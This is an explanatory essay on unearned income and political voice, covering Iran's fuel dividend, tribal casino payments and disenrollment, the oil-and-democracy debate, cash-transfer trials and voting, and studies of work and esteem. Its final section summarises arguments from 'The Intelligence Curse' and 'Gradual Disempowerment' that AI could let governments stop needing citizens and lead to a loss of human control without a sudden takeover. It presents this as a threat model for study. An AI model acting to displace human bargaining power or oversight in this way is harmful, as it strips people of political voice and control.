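The rule has also been fairly easy to keep because the fund has grown fast. In 2001, 4 percent of the fund was only about 25 billion kroner, and as it grew, governments could spend far more almost every year without breaking the limit. Alaska's politicians, by contrast, had to divide a budget under pressure. It is hard to know whether Norwegians would be as patient if the fund stopped growing and parliament had to choose between the rule and their pensions.

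### Iran's shrinking payment

Iran had long shared its oil wealth by selling its people very cheap fuel, which favored richer households, as cheap electricity does in the Gulf. In December 2010 the government of President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad sharply raised energy and bread prices, and the price of rationed gasoline quadrupled. In return, the government offered every resident citizen 455,000 rials a month, then about $45, and more than 70 million people received it. The payments came to more than a quarter of a typical household's income. The government put the first payments into people's bank accounts before it raised prices, to show them they would be compensated.

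The payments were close to a universal basic income, and they helped the government raise prices without mass protests. But the amount was fixed in rials, with no rule for raising it. The payments also cost more than the higher prices brought in, so the government borrowed, which added to inflation. International sanctions then cut oil exports and the value of the currency. By early 2014, inflation had roughly halved what each payment could buy. By the spring of 2022, each payment was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate, and the government introduced larger payments for most households.

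Iran's dividend was fixed in rials, so inflation reduced its value without the government having to vote for a cut, as Alaska's legislators do every year. Inflation also undid the other half of the reform, the increase in fuel prices. Those were fixed in rials too, so fuel became cheap again compared with other goods, and much of the old subsidy returned.

### Casino payments and tribal membership

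Native American nations have also had to decide whether to share a windfall as cash. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims with 44 million acres and more than $900 million, partly to clear the way for the oil pipeline. Hammond advised Alaska Natives to pool the money in one fund and pay everyone the same dividend. They set up more than 200 corporations instead. Some have paid shareholders as much as $50,000 in a year, and others less than $500.

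Elsewhere in the United States, payments to tribal members have come mostly from casinos. A 1988 federal law lets a tribe pay casino profits to its members per head only if the Interior Department approves its plan, which must also provide for tribal government and services. Many tribes make no such payments. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina has divided half of its casino profits among its members since 1996, and a few small tribes near big cities have paid each adult hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

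Large payments give tribal members a reason to keep the tribe small. If 1,000 members share $50 million, each gets $50,000, and expelling 200 of them raises that to $62,500. Members may vote on expulsions that they will profit from, and since a Supreme Court decision in 1978, federal courts have mostly left membership decisions to the tribes. Alaska's voters might also like to share their dividend with fewer people, but *Zobel* limits how far they can favor some residents over others.

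The Pechanga Band in southern California removed more than 200 adults from its rolls in 2004 and 2006, when members reportedly received well over $100,000 a year. Its leaders said they were correcting errors about ancestry, much as Kuwait's officials say they are correcting fraud. In *Dismembered* (2017), David and Shelly Hulse Wilkins counted about eighty Native nations that had expelled members, mostly since casino gambling spread.

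The evidence that larger payments cause these disputes is suggestive but not strong. It consists mainly of case histories, and journalists are more likely to report an expulsion when a lot of money is involved. Tribes often keep their payment amounts private, which makes it hard to compare expulsion rates between tribes that pay more and tribes that pay less. The tribes that pay most also tend to be small, and some, especially in California, had disputed membership rolls before they had casinos.

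Not every tribe fits this pattern. The Eastern Band has shared its profits for three decades without expulsions on Pechanga's scale. The Nooksack Tribe in Washington State expelled about 300 people in 2016, although it had little casino money to share. The Cherokee Nation in Oklahoma, which does not pay casino profits per head, voted in 2007 to exclude descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved. The descendants regained their citizenship only after a federal court ruled in their favor ten years later.

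## Does unearned money weaken political voice?

Unearned money could weaken political voice in two ways. A government funded by rents, such as oil revenue, may have less reason to answer to its citizens, and citizens who receive money without working may lose interest in politics. There is good evidence that since about 1980 oil has helped dictatorships survive, but much weaker evidence that it destroys democracies. There is even less evidence that receiving money makes citizens lose interest in politics. Most studies find that people who receive unconditional cash vote about as often as before, or somewhat more often.

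### Oil and the survival of dictatorships

In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), the political scientist Michael Ross reviewed more than a decade of research and found strong support for the claim that authoritarian countries with a lot of oil are less likely to become democracies. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully made that transition. Countries that became democratic early and stayed that way, such as Spain and Portugal, had little or no oil. Oil is the only natural resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy.

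The usual explanation, which Beblawi gave for the Gulf, is that a ruler with oil can tax less and spend more. But oil also pays for soldiers and police, and it makes power more valuable. A president who controls $10 billion a year in oil money has much more to lose by accepting defeat in an election than the president of a poor country does. If this last explanation is right, oil could keep a dictator in power without making citizens any less eager to get rid of him.

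The link might also run the other way, since bad governments may ruin every industry except oil. Early studies were open to this problem because they often measured oil exports as a share of the economy. Ross points out that the United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria, but Americans were rich enough to burn theirs at home, so Nigeria looked far more dependent on oil. Many later studies instead use the value of the oil a country produces per person. Dictators could still pump oil faster than elected governments do, but oil companies tend to avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much mining investment per square kilometer as developing countries. If oil had no effect on politics, we would expect democracies to produce more of it.

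### Comparing countries with their own past

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo raised a harder objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Saudi Arabia and Spain differ in religion, history and much else besides oil, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800. If oil harms democracy, Venezuela should have become less democratic as it relied more on oil. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and found this pattern in only eight. In 19 others, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the remaining 26 showed no clear pattern.

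Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and argued that most of those two centuries had little to do with oil. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. For decades afterward, foreign companies such as Exxon kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries, so rulers could not use that money to buy support. Then governments took over the industry, mostly in the 1970s. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

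Soon afterward, oil producers began to democratize more slowly than other countries. From 1940 to 1980, countries with at least $100 of oil income per person became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as others. After 1980, the others did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 per person as oil producers, the others' rate was five times as high.

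They also objected that comparing oil countries only with their own past leaves out what happened elsewhere. Suppose the average democracy score rose from 20 to 30 in oil countries over thirty years, but from 30 to 60 in other countries. The oil countries improved but fell far behind the others. The real scores followed a similar pattern. Many dictatorships became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, but oil states mostly did not.

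The two sides also disagree because they measured different things. Haber and Menaldo looked mainly for changes in democracy soon after changes in oil income. But a ruler who has received $10 billion a year in oil income for twenty years probably has savings. If that income falls to $6 billion, he can still pay the civil servants and the army, and he stays in power. A test based on yearly changes would find no connection between oil and his survival, even if he is still in office because of those twenty years of income. When Andersen and Ross allowed five years instead of one for oil to affect politics, the estimated effect grew almost fivefold. Ross concluded that both sides may be right, because a high level of oil income helps dictators last while a short-term increase has no consistent effect.

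Even so, the estimated effect is not very large, and it depends on when the change began. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they include democracies, where oil seems to have no effect on average. They also admit that they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. Oil prices rose sharply in the same decade, which would have enriched governments even without nationalization.

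Oil may also help democracy, because it makes countries richer and richer countries tend to be more democratic. Michael Herb suggested in 2005 that this benefit might cancel out the harm. According to Ross, the economists Alexeev and Conrad tried to measure both effects and found that the harm was larger.

### Is the curse mainly a Gulf problem?

Studies of oil and democracy disagree, and Ahmadov (2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 of them in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*. Overall, more oil was associated with less democracy. The link was too strong to dismiss as trivial, but it varied considerably among regions. Pooling reduces chance errors, which tend to offset each other, but it doesn't correct a mistake that many of the studies share.

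Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), argue that better measures of oil wealth have invalidated much of the earliest research, and that very few current studies can convincingly separate the effect of oil from its causes. They accept that oil affects politics, but think any resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, while political outcomes have varied among those in Africa and Southeast Asia. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers and long-standing dictatorships, became democracies around the end of the twentieth century.

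Smith and Waldner also doubt that small Gulf states such as Qatar should count as independent evidence. Oil gave outside powers a reason to protect these states, which their larger neighbors might otherwise have absorbed. Similar sheikhdoms that had no oil and lost their independence do not appear in the data, so nobody can check whether they would have stayed autocratic too. When Smith and Waldner correct for this survivorship bias, they find no general curse, and they think oil may have helped some new democracies survive.

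Outside the Gulf, the oil-rich countries that had never become democratic by 2008 also included Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia. Malaysia's ruling coalition lost an election in 2018, after six decades in power. *Oil discoveries and democracy* uses a method like Eibl and Hertog's to estimate how democratic countries would have been without their largest oil finds. On average, their actual level of democracy was 8 percent below that estimate. India and Colombia were already highly democratic before their discoveries peaked, and neither changed significantly.

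The strongest evidence still comes from the Gulf, so the same effect may not occur everywhere a government receives a large rent. But several kinds of research show a contrast between countries that had democratic institutions before the money arrived and countries that did not, and Norway and Alaska also fit this pattern.

### Oil in democracies

Researchers disagree much more about what oil does to existing democracies. Ross describes some studies that find it makes them more stable and others that find no effect. A smaller group finds that it stabilizes rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers poorer ones. Researchers have had few oil-rich democracies to study, and a single country's history can support more than one view. Oil money arguably helped Venezuela remain a democracy for decades, but it also paid for the popular programs of Hugo Chávez, who weakened the courts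 and the press while winning elections.

Oil seems to help whoever is already in office. In a dictatorship, that keeps the regime in power. An elected politician can use the money to win votes, but rivals can promise voters the same money, as candidates in Alaska do with the dividend. Seven studies of local or state politics in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States found that windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. But in Brazilian towns that received oil money, the advantage lasted for only one election.

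A windfall can still make elections worse. In Brazil, when federal transfers to towns rose by 10 percent, auditors found corruption 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. In parts of India with valuable minerals, candidates with criminal records won more often when world mineral prices rose. People in these places could still vote out a bad official, but they may have had fewer good candidates to choose from.

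### Does paying taxes make people demand more?

Rentier state theorists also claimed that citizens demand less of a government that does not tax them. This claim is easier to test than claims about the history of dictatorships, because researchers can arrange for some people to be taxed and others not.

Jonathan Weigel studied a tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The provincial government sent property tax collectors door to door in some of the city's 356 neighborhoods, chosen at random. Most residents had never been asked to pay a formal tax before. Only 11.6 percent of owners in these neighborhoods paid, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere. But the campaign made residents about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government,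 an increase of 31 percent. For the average participant, the time and travel involved were worth about as much as a household earned in a day.

Most people in the taxed neighborhoods did not pay, so the increase probably did not come only from taxpayers who wanted something in return. Residents also came to believe that the government had more revenue and a greater duty to provide services. If these beliefs matter more than paying does, people might make similar demands over oil money, provided they know how much there is.

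The evidence is divided on whether unearned money weakens political voice. In an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district in Indonesia, Laura Paler encouraged some participants to think of public money as taxes and others to think of it as a windfall. Ross reports that the tax group did more to monitor officials and the windfall group did not. But Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) found in experiments in Ghana and Uganda that people were just as willing to hold the government to account over oil revenue and foreign aid as over taxes. Taxes may be only one of the things that prompt people to scrutinize their government.

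These experiments tested only the half of the theory about what citizens are willing to do. The other half is about how rulers behave when they don't need taxpayers. Researchers can't create that situation in an experiment, so the evidence has to come from history and from comparisons between countries. Citizens can lose their say even when they stay interested in politics, as Kuwaitis did when the emir closed parliament.

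### Do people who receive money stop voting?

Demosthenes thought festival payments had made the Athenians tame. Modern researchers have tested this idea mostly by studying whether people who receive cash still vote.

The most informative experiment took place in Finland, where in 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of an unemployment benefit of about the same size. They kept the money even if they found a job or stopped looking for one. About 173,000 others stayed on the ordinary benefit, which they could lose if they did not follow the employment office's plan for them. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) matches both groups to official voting records. Many areas did not yet keep these records electronically, so the results for the April 2017 local elections cover only 655 recipients and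 nearly 54,000 others.

About 36 percent of the comparison group voted, and turnout among recipients was about 3 points higher, or roughly 19 extra voters. A difference this large would arise by chance 5 to 10 percent of the time. The result is clearer for the middle half of the group, whose age, education and other characteristics suggested they were neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote. Their turnout rose by 6 to 8 points, while turnout among the rest did not change significantly. In the 2019 national election, after the payments had ended, turnout in the middle half was still about 5 points higher. By 2021 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

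The extra votes do not seem to have come from extra money. Only recipients who found work had more income than they would have had otherwise, because they received both a wage and the €560. Yet turnout rose by 5 points among recipients who were unemployed for most of 2017, whose income had hardly changed, and did not rise among those who worked for most of the year. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that turnout rose because the payment had no conditions. In a survey, recipients also expressed more trust in parliament and politicians. Someone who no longer has to prove to an official that he is looking for work may well feel better about the state. But the difference between the two groups of recipients could be due to chance, and most people did not answer the survey. Many recipients also still had to meet the old conditions to claim other benefits.

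An American trial did the reverse, giving people much more money without changing the government's rules. Nonprofit organizations paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, and paid 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on voting or other political activity. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an increase as large as the voting gap between richer and poorer Americans would predict. Trust in government did not change either.

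The recipients did come to like their state governors slightly more, although the governors had nothing to do with the money. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* suggests that people in a better mood may think better of whoever is in office. In interviews, nearly all the recipients said the payments had not changed their political activity, and the trial gives no sign that $12,000 a year made anyone more politically docile. One woman had begun going to political events, but that was because of a friend she had made while volunteering at a health clinic. Others avoided politics because they found it too angry or stressful, which was also common among people who received only $50.

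### Alaska's two payments

Alaska's dividend lets researchers study a payment that has lasted for decades and reaches almost everyone. Checks go out about a month before the November elections, and their size varies from year to year. James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, found that increasing the check by 10 percent, or about $180, raised turnout by 1.4 percentage points in elections for governor. The effect was concentrated among young people, poor people and racial minorities. The money seemed to make poorer people less apathetic rather than help them with the practical costs of voting, such as travel.

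Other research compares Alaska with the rest of the country before and after the dividend began in 1982, and also finds that turnout rose. Estimates of the increase in the first election range from about 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on which other factors are taken into account. These estimates are shaky because they rest on a single state. In November 1982 Alaskans were also choosing a new governor and deciding whether to pay for moving the state capital, either of which could have brought out more voters. Studying the size of the check avoids relying on the 1982 election, but every Alaskan receives the same amount in a given year, so the effect of a large check is hard to separate from the effects of other events that year.

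A much smaller study of an older Alaskan payment found the opposite. From 1973 the state paid a Longevity Bonus of $100 a month to people aged 65 or over who had lived in Alaska for at least 25 years. In a preliminary draft, *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, Mahdavi (2019) examined 448 registered voters whose first checks arrived in the months before or after the 1976 election. Officials put applications into numbered bins and did not always process them in order, so who was paid first depended partly on luck. People who received a check before the election were 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote.

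In Fairbanks, for example, 12 of 20 early recipients voted, compared with 30 of 35 people who were paid later. Five more votes from the early recipients would have made the two groups' turnout almost equal. Mahdavi suggests that people with new money might go hunting or take a trip instead of voting, but there is no information about how they spent it. There are also no records of their voting in earlier elections, so the early recipients may already have been less regular voters.

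### Cherokee parents and their children

When the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing its casino profits in 1996, researchers were already following local children for a mental health study. Randall Akee and colleagues later compared Cherokee families, who received the payments, with neighbors who did not. In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), they found no effect on whether parents voted. But children from poorer families who had grown up with the extra income were around 9 percentage points more likely to vote as adults.

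The children's result suggests that a steady income may affect political participation through schooling, health or a calmer home, and that a study lasting two or three years would miss this. Most of the parents were already in the habit of voting or not voting long before the casino opened, and several thousand dollars a year did not change that.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies look less contradictory once we ask what each of them compared.

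| Payment | Who paid | Main difference between the groups | Difference in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's basic income | National government | Fewer conditions, usually similar income | Up about 3 points |
| American trial | Nonprofits | $950 more a month | None found |
| Alaska's dividend | State government | Size of the check that year | Up 1.4 points for $180 more, in elections for governor |
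| Longevity Bonus | State government | First check before or after the election | Down 10 to 20 points |
| Cherokee casino payments | Tribal government | Whether the family received payments | No change for parents, up for children from poorer families |

The amount of money cannot explain the pattern. If every $180 raised turnout by 1.4 points, as in Alaska, the American trial's extra $11,400 a year should have raised it by almost 90 points. Even if each additional dollar mattered less than the one before, it would be odd for a slightly larger dividend to raise turnout when $950 a month did not.

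OpenResearch thinks the source of the money matters. People may vote after receiving a government payment because they credit the government for it, whereas a gift from a nonprofit gives them no particular reason to vote. This fits the results from Finland and Alaska's dividend. It also fits the results for the Cherokee parents, whose money came from the tribe rather than from the American governments whose elections the researchers studied. Alaskans have an even more direct reason to vote, because the governor can veto part of their dividend. But Sightline, a Seattle research organization, notes that the dividend was not controversial until oil prices fell in the mid-2010s, so a fight over its size would not explain higher turnout in the 1980s.

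The conditions attached to payments may also affect whether recipients vote, and Finland provides the best evidence for this. Hirvonen and colleagues also cite the political scientist Joe Soss, who studied American mothers on welfare in the 1990s. The mothers learned from dealing with welfare offices that government did not listen to people like them, and they voted less. If that is right, poor relief may have discouraged recipients from voting even after lawmakers allowed them to vote. A payment without supervision would avoid this problem, even if it did not make anyone richer.

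The Longevity Bonus result is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Both groups knew they would receive the money, so the study can show only what happens when a first check arrives shortly before an election. But the dividend also arrives shortly before elections, and it seems to raise turnout. The study's small sample and missing voting histories probably explain its result better than timing does. The two randomized trials deserve more weight, and neither found that recipients withdrew from politics.

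But neither trial offered a permanent income to live on. The Finns knew their payments would stop after two years, and the Americans knew theirs would after three. Social Security comes closer, since many retired Americans depend on it for the rest of their lives. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (2002), Andrea Campbell found that poorer retirees were more likely than richer ones to take political action over the program, by writing to politicians or voting with it in mind. In most other areas of American politics, richer people are more active. Poorer retirees had more at stake because the pension made up more of their income. They also believed they had earned it, which may have made them more willing to defend it.

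## Do people who need no wage stop working or lose their standing?

Cash payments have so far reduced work slightly or not at all, but no study has given people a full wage for life. Researchers know more about what happens to people who lose their jobs. A job seems to give many of them something that the same amount of money does not, though this may be partly because they live among people who expect them to work.

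### What cash does to employment

Because nearly every Alaskan receives the state's dividend, economists cannot compare recipients with other Alaskans. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead compares Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states that closely matched it before the payments began. Changes in that average afterward suggest what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend. The paper detects no effect on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, but the data do not show whether full-time workers cut their hours or people without jobs took part-time ones.

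Jones and Marinescu calculated from the behavior of lottery winners that the extra income alone should have lowered employment by about 1.7 percentage points. But Alaskans also spend their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then need more staff, and this should have raised employment by about 1.0 point. The expected net effect was therefore a fall of 0.7 points, while their main estimate was a rise of 0.1. An effect of less than a point would be easy to miss in a single state. The result also might not carry over to a payment funded by taxes on residents, because the taxes would leave them less to spend locally.

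The American trial of $1,000 a month had no effect on voting, but it did reduce work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be in the labor market than people who received $50 a month. Excluding the payments, recipients' incomes were about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much.

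Each extra dollar reduced recipients' own income by about 16 cents. They used the free time mostly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of jobs and could rule out even small increases in time spent on child care, although supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the security to find better jobs or look after their children. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second.

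Many smaller trials appear more encouraging. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, a review for the American Enterprise Institute, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) counted 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Thirty of them assigned payments at random and published results on employment. In those thirty, the payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but individual results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.0. In the four trials that paid at least 500 people, including the $1,000-a-month trial, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points.

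Chance probably explains much of the spread. Half of the thirty trials paid 151 people or fewer. If a trial compares 150 recipients with 150 others, and about half of each group would have had jobs anyway, chance alone will often produce a gap of 5 or 6 percentage points. The small trials also lost track of many participants, and the largest trial, in Los Angeles, lost 55 percent of its original sample. People who stop answering surveys may differ from those who continue. All thirty trials overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic or its aftermath, when the job market was unusual and the government was sending out checks of its own.

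### Why these payments did not replace a wage

A full-time job at $15 an hour pays about $31,000 a year. The average Alaskan family received about $3,900 in dividends, according to Jones and Marinescu, and the thirty trials paid an average of $7,177 a year for about nineteen months. Even the $1,000-a-month trial added only about 40 percent to a typical recipient's household income, and it ended after three years. A thirty-year-old who quit work when it began would have needed a job again at thirty-three and would have had to explain the gap to employers.

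Larger and more lasting sums seem to reduce earnings more. Corinth and Mayhew cite a study of American lottery winners, who earned 52 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income. If someone earning $31,000 began to receive another $31,000 without working, their earnings would fall by about $5,000 at 16 cents per dollar and by about $16,000 at 52 cents. Neither figure implies that the average person would stop working, but both come from societies where most other adults had jobs. People who retire on a pension they can live on usually do stop, though they are also older and often tired of their jobs.

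### An unemployed village

The best-known study of life without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile factory closed at the start of the Great Depression. Researchers from Vienna studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932. To avoid appearing as reporters, they handed out clothing, ran a sewing class and offered medical care while they collected information. Their material included records on 478 families and time sheets from eighty people (Migrant Knowledge, 2020). Paul Lazarsfeld, who directed the study, wrote in *An unemployed village* (1932) that only eighty villagers still had work, but *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, estimates that about half of the workers were unemployed.

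The villagers had far more free time than before, but many did less with it. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, in *Marienthal* (1933), reported that loans from the workers' library fell by 49 percent in two years, although it had stopped charging and recently acquired another library's books. The Social Democratic Party lost a third of its members, even though it charged the unemployed almost nothing. Subscriptions to its serious newspaper fell by 60 percent, while a lighter paper that cost the unemployed more than twice as much lost only 27 percent. Turnout stayed above 90 percent, but voting was compulsory, so election records would not have shown that the villagers were withdrawing from politics.

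Villagers also informed on one another more often. The authorities received nine reports of people working while on unemployment relief in 1928 and 1929, and twenty-eight in the next two years, of which twenty-one were unfounded.

Many of the researchers were socialists, and Clavey (2019) notes in *Resiliency or Resignation* that the study's admirers have largely overlooked its political origins. The researchers' politics might well have made them quick to see despair in a shrinking party, but it is harder to explain the library's records by their politics.

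The villagers of Marienthal were poor as well as jobless, so we can't infer from them what people would do with a secure income and no job. Household incomes had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages, half the suppers were coffee and a little bread, and relief shrank the longer a person was out of work. The researchers grouped villagers by attitude and found that the "unbroken," who still made plans, had an average income of 34 schillings a month, while the "broken," who had given up, had 23. Poverty may have broken people's spirits, or the more energetic may have found ways to bring in money. The relief rules also added to the idleness, since a man who earned a little on the side could lose his benefit.

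In 2020 Austria's employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the same municipality. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, matched participants in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to start four months earlier. Those already at work had more structured days and more social contact than those still waiting, and felt more useful and better recognized. They also had more money, so this trial cannot separate the effect of the job from that of the income either.

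### The same money, with and without a job

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did separate them in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, an eight-week experiment in Bangladesh with 745 Rohingya refugees, members of a mostly Muslim minority who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The refugees could not legally take formal jobs, and only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups by neighborhood. They offered one group a job recording what fifteen neighbors were doing at four points in the day, which took about two and a half hours. Another group received the same money just for answering a short weekly survey.

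| Group | Weekly pay | Days of work a week | Change in well-being index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 50 taka ($0.60) | None | – |
| Cash | 450 taka ($5.30) | None | +0.06, too small to tell from zero |
| Work | 450 taka on average | About 3 | +0.21 |

The index combined measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than the comparison group. They also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, and a wish to please the researchers would not easily explain that result. After the eight weeks, about 70 percent said they would work another week without pay. More than half of all the workers turned down 200 taka for an easy survey in order to work that unpaid week.

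The cash was probably enough to double what a refugee could consume, and it raised life satisfaction, as the job did. But the job was light, part-time work in a place with very little else to do, and Hussam and colleagues warn against extending the result to other kinds of work. Packing boxes in a warehouse, for example, might not have the same effect.

### Structure and esteem

A job organizes a person's day, and Marienthal suggests that this matters. The researchers noticed that women walked through the village faster than men and stopped less often. The women, whom the researchers described as unpaid rather than unemployed, still had households to run, and that work gave them a routine.

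In the refugee camp, the evidence that structure matters is weaker. The researchers gave some workers a calendar showing all their workdays in advance and told the others their schedule a week at a time. Knowing the schedule further ahead made no difference to well-being, and people who had been more idle before the experiment did not gain more from the job. Structure may still matter, because both groups had a task to complete, and well-being declined with each day since they had last worked.

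The camp experiment gives more support to the claim about esteem, particularly within the family. Participants rated their value to their family on a scale where ten was the person who contributed most. Men rated themselves higher when they had the job but lower when they received only the cash, while women rated themselves higher in both cases. The job did much less for people's sense of their value to the wider community. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men used to being breadwinners saw the payment as a handout. Gulf governments may have avoided some of the embarrassment of a handout by giving citizens public jobs instead of a dividend.

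### Busyness as a mark of rank

Many Americans now associate high status with a lack of free time, the reverse of the conspicuous leisure Veblen described. In *Conspicuous Consumption of Time* (2017), Silvia Bellezza, Neeru Paharia and Anat Keinan asked people to judge the social status of a man who either worked long hours and had a full calendar or did not work and lived at leisure. Americans gave the busy man higher status, while Italians gave it to the man of leisure.

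The American participants seemed to reason that a busy person must have abilities that employers and clients want. The effect was stronger among people who believed that hard work leads to success. However, the participants were judging imaginary strangers, and few people would envy a cleaner who is busy because she needs two jobs. Still, the contrast with Italy shows that people in two rich countries can interpret the same free time in opposite ways. If busyness impresses people because it signals scarce talent, it should impress them less once machines can do the work better.

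### Keynes and the idle rich

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and that people would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mainly because they would want something to do. He was roughly right about living standards, but full-time employees in most rich countries still work more than twice those hours. Keynes himself suggested a possible reason. Besides the needs we feel whatever our neighbors have, we want things that make us feel superior to them, and that desire may have no limit.

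Keynes thought with "dread" about a future in which people no longer needed to work, because they had trained for so long to strive and not to enjoy. He saw the rich of his day as a discouraging early example, since he thought most of those with an independent income but no duties or ties had failed disastrously at living well. But he expected people to learn to use their freedom better with more experience, and to stop admiring the pursuit of money for its own sake.

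In the 2026 essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier considers what people would do if AI took over all necessary work. Collier thinks they could easily find meaning without jobs, as most people in history did, but worries about how they would get the respect they still need from their peers. A job lets people earn that respect for what they do. Without one, they would have to rely on whom they know and which group they belong to, and groups that provide respect this way tend to exclude outsiders and punish members who behave differently.

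Collier's examples include the courtiers of Versailles, who fought over who could wear which hat in front of a duke, and rich women in an American city in the 1980s who sat on charity boards. One of these women admitted that the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her. Collier also describes working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston, who had jobs but took little pride in them. They cared about their standing with relatives and childhood friends, and boys who did too well at school risked being bullied.

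These groups had other reasons to be exclusive. Courtiers competed for one king's favor, the women guarded a privileged position, and the Bostonians had good grounds to distrust the outsiders who ran their city and soon demolished their neighborhood. Retired people also live without jobs, and most do not form closed clans. Still, people with plenty of money and time may spend both on defending their rank, a risk that Collier identifies and Keynes largely ignored.

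### Does it matter whether other people work?

If unemployment hurts mainly because it sets a person apart, it should hurt less where it is common. Using British survey data, Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that losing a job lowered people's well-being less, especially men's, where more of those around them were also out of work.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found something similar in German data in *Changing Identity* (2014). Long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, while people who retired from a job showed little change. The unemployed had no job before or after retiring, so their days may not have changed much, but nobody now expected them to look for work. Their increased satisfaction is hard to explain if people need work itself.

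Marienthal and the refugee camp seem to be counterexamples, because people in both places suffered from joblessness even though it was normal there. Hunger and fear of the future could explain much of the misery in Marienthal. In the camp, the men had grown up expecting to support their families, and two years among other unemployed refugees had evidently not changed that. Expectations learned in childhood may last for decades after the jobs they were based on disappear.

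People who never expected to work for a living, such as French nobles, felt no shame about it, but they could look down on people who worked. Retirement is open to nearly everyone and gives retirees no such privilege. Most retirees had careers, though, so their contentment is weak evidence of how someone who had never had a job would feel at forty.

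## How far do the historical cases carry over to AI?

Some writers fear that AI will give governments what oil gave the Gulf monarchies, a source of wealth that does not depend on their citizens' work. Others expect governments to share that wealth, as rich countries have shared earlier gains. The historical cases support the fear that people would lose political voice more than the fear that they would end up poor, and the danger looks smaller for countries that already hold free elections. No case settles the matter, because all of them still required somebody's labor, even if it was that of slaves or migrants.

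### Why governments might need their citizens less

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that AI will weaken the motive of governments and companies to invest in ordinary people, much as they think oil has done. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion about governments. It is part of their broader argument that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by AI. The two works' arguments about the state combine as follows:

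1. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, and to staff the offices that carry out the law.
2. This need gives citizens bargaining power. A government that wants more revenue has a reason to build schools, and one that relies on soldiers cannot safely mistreat the families they come from. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders.
3. AI could meet all three needs. Companies that own AI would pay most of the taxes, machines would do much of the policing and fighting, and software would run the offices.
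4. Governments would then gain less by educating citizens or listening to them, and would risk less by ignoring them.
5. Over time they would do less of both, even if elections continued.

Drago and Laine are not reassured by the common reply that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may still want a human teacher, but someone has to fund the school, and the government would no longer get a productive taxpayer in return. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, company taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those of oil, Drago and Laine would see that as a sign that the curse had begun.

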